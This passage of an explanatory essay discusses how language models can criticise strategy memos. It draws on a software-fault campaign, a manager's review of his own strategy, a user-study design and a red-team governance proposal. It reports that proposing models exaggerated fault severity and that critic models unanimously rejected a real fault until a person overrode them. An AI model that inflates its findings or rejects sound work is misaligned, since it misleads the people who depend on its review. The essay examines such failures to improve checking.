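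Both critics in the first stage, and one of the three in the second, saw only the claim and not the advocate's reasoning, so a persuasive case could not influence them. The BCG consultants, by contrast, read GPT-4's best arguments before deciding whether to object. An executive could set up a similar check by giving a critic the memo's claims and the source documents but not the memo's supporting argument.

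The process rejected about 135 candidates, or 79%. Software maintainers and standards committees outside Agarwal's control then accepted many of the surviving findings. The critics also lowered the estimated severity of a fault in 8 of the 9 cases Agarwal measured, which suggests that the models proposing faults tended to exaggerate them.

Early in the campaign, ten reviewers, including a stronger model assigned to settle disputes, all wrongly agreed that a program had a fault. Another copy of the model that had not seen the earlier discussion then ran the program on three test cases and found that it behaved correctly. The reviewers had all relied on the same false assumption, so an eleventh reviewer would probably not have helped. Agarwal then made a practical test compulsory.

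Reviewers also unanimously rejected a real fault because they believed nobody could trigger it in practice. The finding survived only because Agarwal overrode them and because another model, assigned to look for ways to trigger the fault, found one. Critics told to refute will sometimes reject sound work. Nobody counted how many of the 135 rejected candidates were real, so the 79% rejection rate doesn't show how often the critics were right.

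Agarwal worked alone, had expert knowledge of the field and changed the process as problems came up. He assigned rejections to stages afterwards and never ran the process with one stage removed, so it isn't clear which parts were necessary. The critic from another developer accounted for only about 3% of the rejections, but these were candidates that had passed every earlier check.

Part of the campaign was more like strategy because it dealt with the text of a technical standard, which can't be tested by running it. In one case, several models from the same family confirmed a supposed defect that was a deliberate decision, recorded only in a list of changes between drafts. A critic of the oven maker's memo could make the same mistake by complaining that the memo ignores a local distributor, when the board had already rejected that distributor for not paying its bills. The critic needs the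 board's minutes because only they would show this.

Agarwal thinks the ten reviewers made the mistake partly because they had been working on standards. The models were used to reasoning about texts, so they reasoned about the program instead of running it. A firm makes the same mistake if it has five models argue about the number of bakeries when it could look the number up in the trade register.

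### Models that review strategy documents

In *Reviewing a strategy with an LLM*, the engineering executive Will Larson describes having a model criticize a strategy he had written with a model's help. The strategy covered how an engineering department should make technical decisions. He recommends giving the text to a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude Opus 4, and asking it to look for reasoning errors and unsubstantiated claims.

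The model flagged that the proposed policies might not follow from the problems the document described. It also flagged that the examples covered only cases where similar policies had worked, that nothing supported the claim that senior engineers spent a lot of time debating software design, and that the document had no plan for testing the strategy. Larson considered the missing test plan probably the most important gap. In Litvak's test on scientific papers, omissions were the errors that every system missed. A missing test plan may be easier to spot because many strategies need one, whereas noticing a missing distributor requires some thought about a particular market.

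Larson's main complaint was that he got far too much feedback. He chose three points to act on: measuring whether a new review group was causing delays, adding a four-week pilot in one part of the department, and deleting arbitrary targets. He then told the model how to handle each point, instead of asking it to respond to the whole critique. Selecting points this way protects sound parts of a document from false objections, if the person choosing knows the subject well.

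He found the revised strategy much better than the first draft, though not perfect. This is one demonstration, judged by the document's author, with no count of false alarms and no evidence about whether the strategy worked. The demonstration shows that a model can raise objections that an experienced manager considers worth acting on. Larson recommends the method mainly to people who have no knowledgeable colleague free to read a draft.

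Choosing among objections takes time that organizations may not have. According to Observer's *The A.I. Risk Nobody Audits* (2026), 90% of 154 American research professionals surveyed said they spend about seven hours a week correcting AI output before senior leaders see it. The survey was for Knit, a market-research company with an interest in the result.

Observer also describes a fault that fact-checking may miss, as may a critic that sees only the finished memo. A market study can be unsound even when every number in it is correct, for instance because it surveyed the wrong customers or asked leading questions. Suppose the oven maker asked 200 bakers whether they would like an oven that halves their energy bills, and 180 said yes. The memo could accurately report 90% interest, but that figure is weak evidence of how many would pay €20,000 for the oven. A critic is more likely to notice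 this if it has the questionnaire as well as the results.

Published evaluations seem to be lacking, both for commercial products in which one model reviews another's strategy report and for AI red teams in government planning. A firm thinking of buying such a product could adapt an experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. Researchers from MIT and Accenture, a consulting firm, gave business researchers ChatGPT's text for two summaries of company profiles. The participants had 70 hours to finish the work and could use any sources. A tool developed at Accenture highlighted possible errors and omissions in the text.

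For strategy, the firm could plant known errors in several memos and give half of its managers a critic's report. It would then count the errors left in the final versions and the sound claims the managers had removed. It should also record how long the managers with the report spent, and give the others the same amount of time to check the memos without one.

### What could test a strategy

One practical test settled a question that ten reviewers had got wrong. No single test can settle a whole strategy, because its claims need different tests and some can't be tested before the firm commits money. But a firm can often test the assumption that a recommendation depends on most.

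Janssen proposes writing down a "falsification condition" for each assumption, an observable result that would show it to be false. This also helps against the kind of defence the BCG consultants met. If the oven maker and the model write down beforehand that the subsidiary makes no sense in a market below €100 million, the model can't correct the figure to €60 million and keep the same recommendation.

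Suppose the memo also assumes that one bakery in ten will order an oven after a sales visit, and the firm can visit 30 bakeries before it opens a subsidiary. A pilot this small is better at exposing a badly wrong assumption than at confirming a right one. If the assumption is right, the chance that no bakery orders is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so 30 refusals would be strong evidence against the memo. Three orders would be weaker evidence in its favour, because there is a 19% chance of getting at least three even if only one bakery in twenty would really order.

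The "tested" grade on Janssen's scale of evidence is too easy to earn for this purpose, because an assumption can qualify through an independent review as well as through a pilot or simulation. Agarwal's ten reviewers each examined and approved the claim, which would arguably have been enough to earn it the grade. If models do the reviewing, the firm should record their agreement separately from the results of practical tests.

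Some of Janssen's other rules address pressure from people who want a plan approved. The red team reports to a committee of the board, and the plan's owner can't narrow its task. Managers may correct factual errors in the red team's report but may not soften or delete findings. Nobody may both argue for the strategy and review it, which would rule out using the chat that generated a memo as that memo's independent critic.

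The July 2026 proposal describes a design but reports no trials. Janssen suggests testing it on past failures, in simulated board meetings with and without the red team's findings, and on a real decision. He also wants independent reviewers to grade the same assumptions to see whether they agree. The simulated meetings would come closest to a controlled experiment, but they could show only whether a board noticed weak assumptions, not whether it chose a better strategy.

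The memo's claim that the local supplier will not cut its prices is especially hard to test with a pilot, because the supplier may ignore a newcomer that sells three ovens and respond only when it starts to lose important customers. A small pilot could make the claim look safer than it is. The firm can still limit its losses if it sells through a distributor for a year or rents premises on a short lease, and decides in advance what price cut would make it withdraw.
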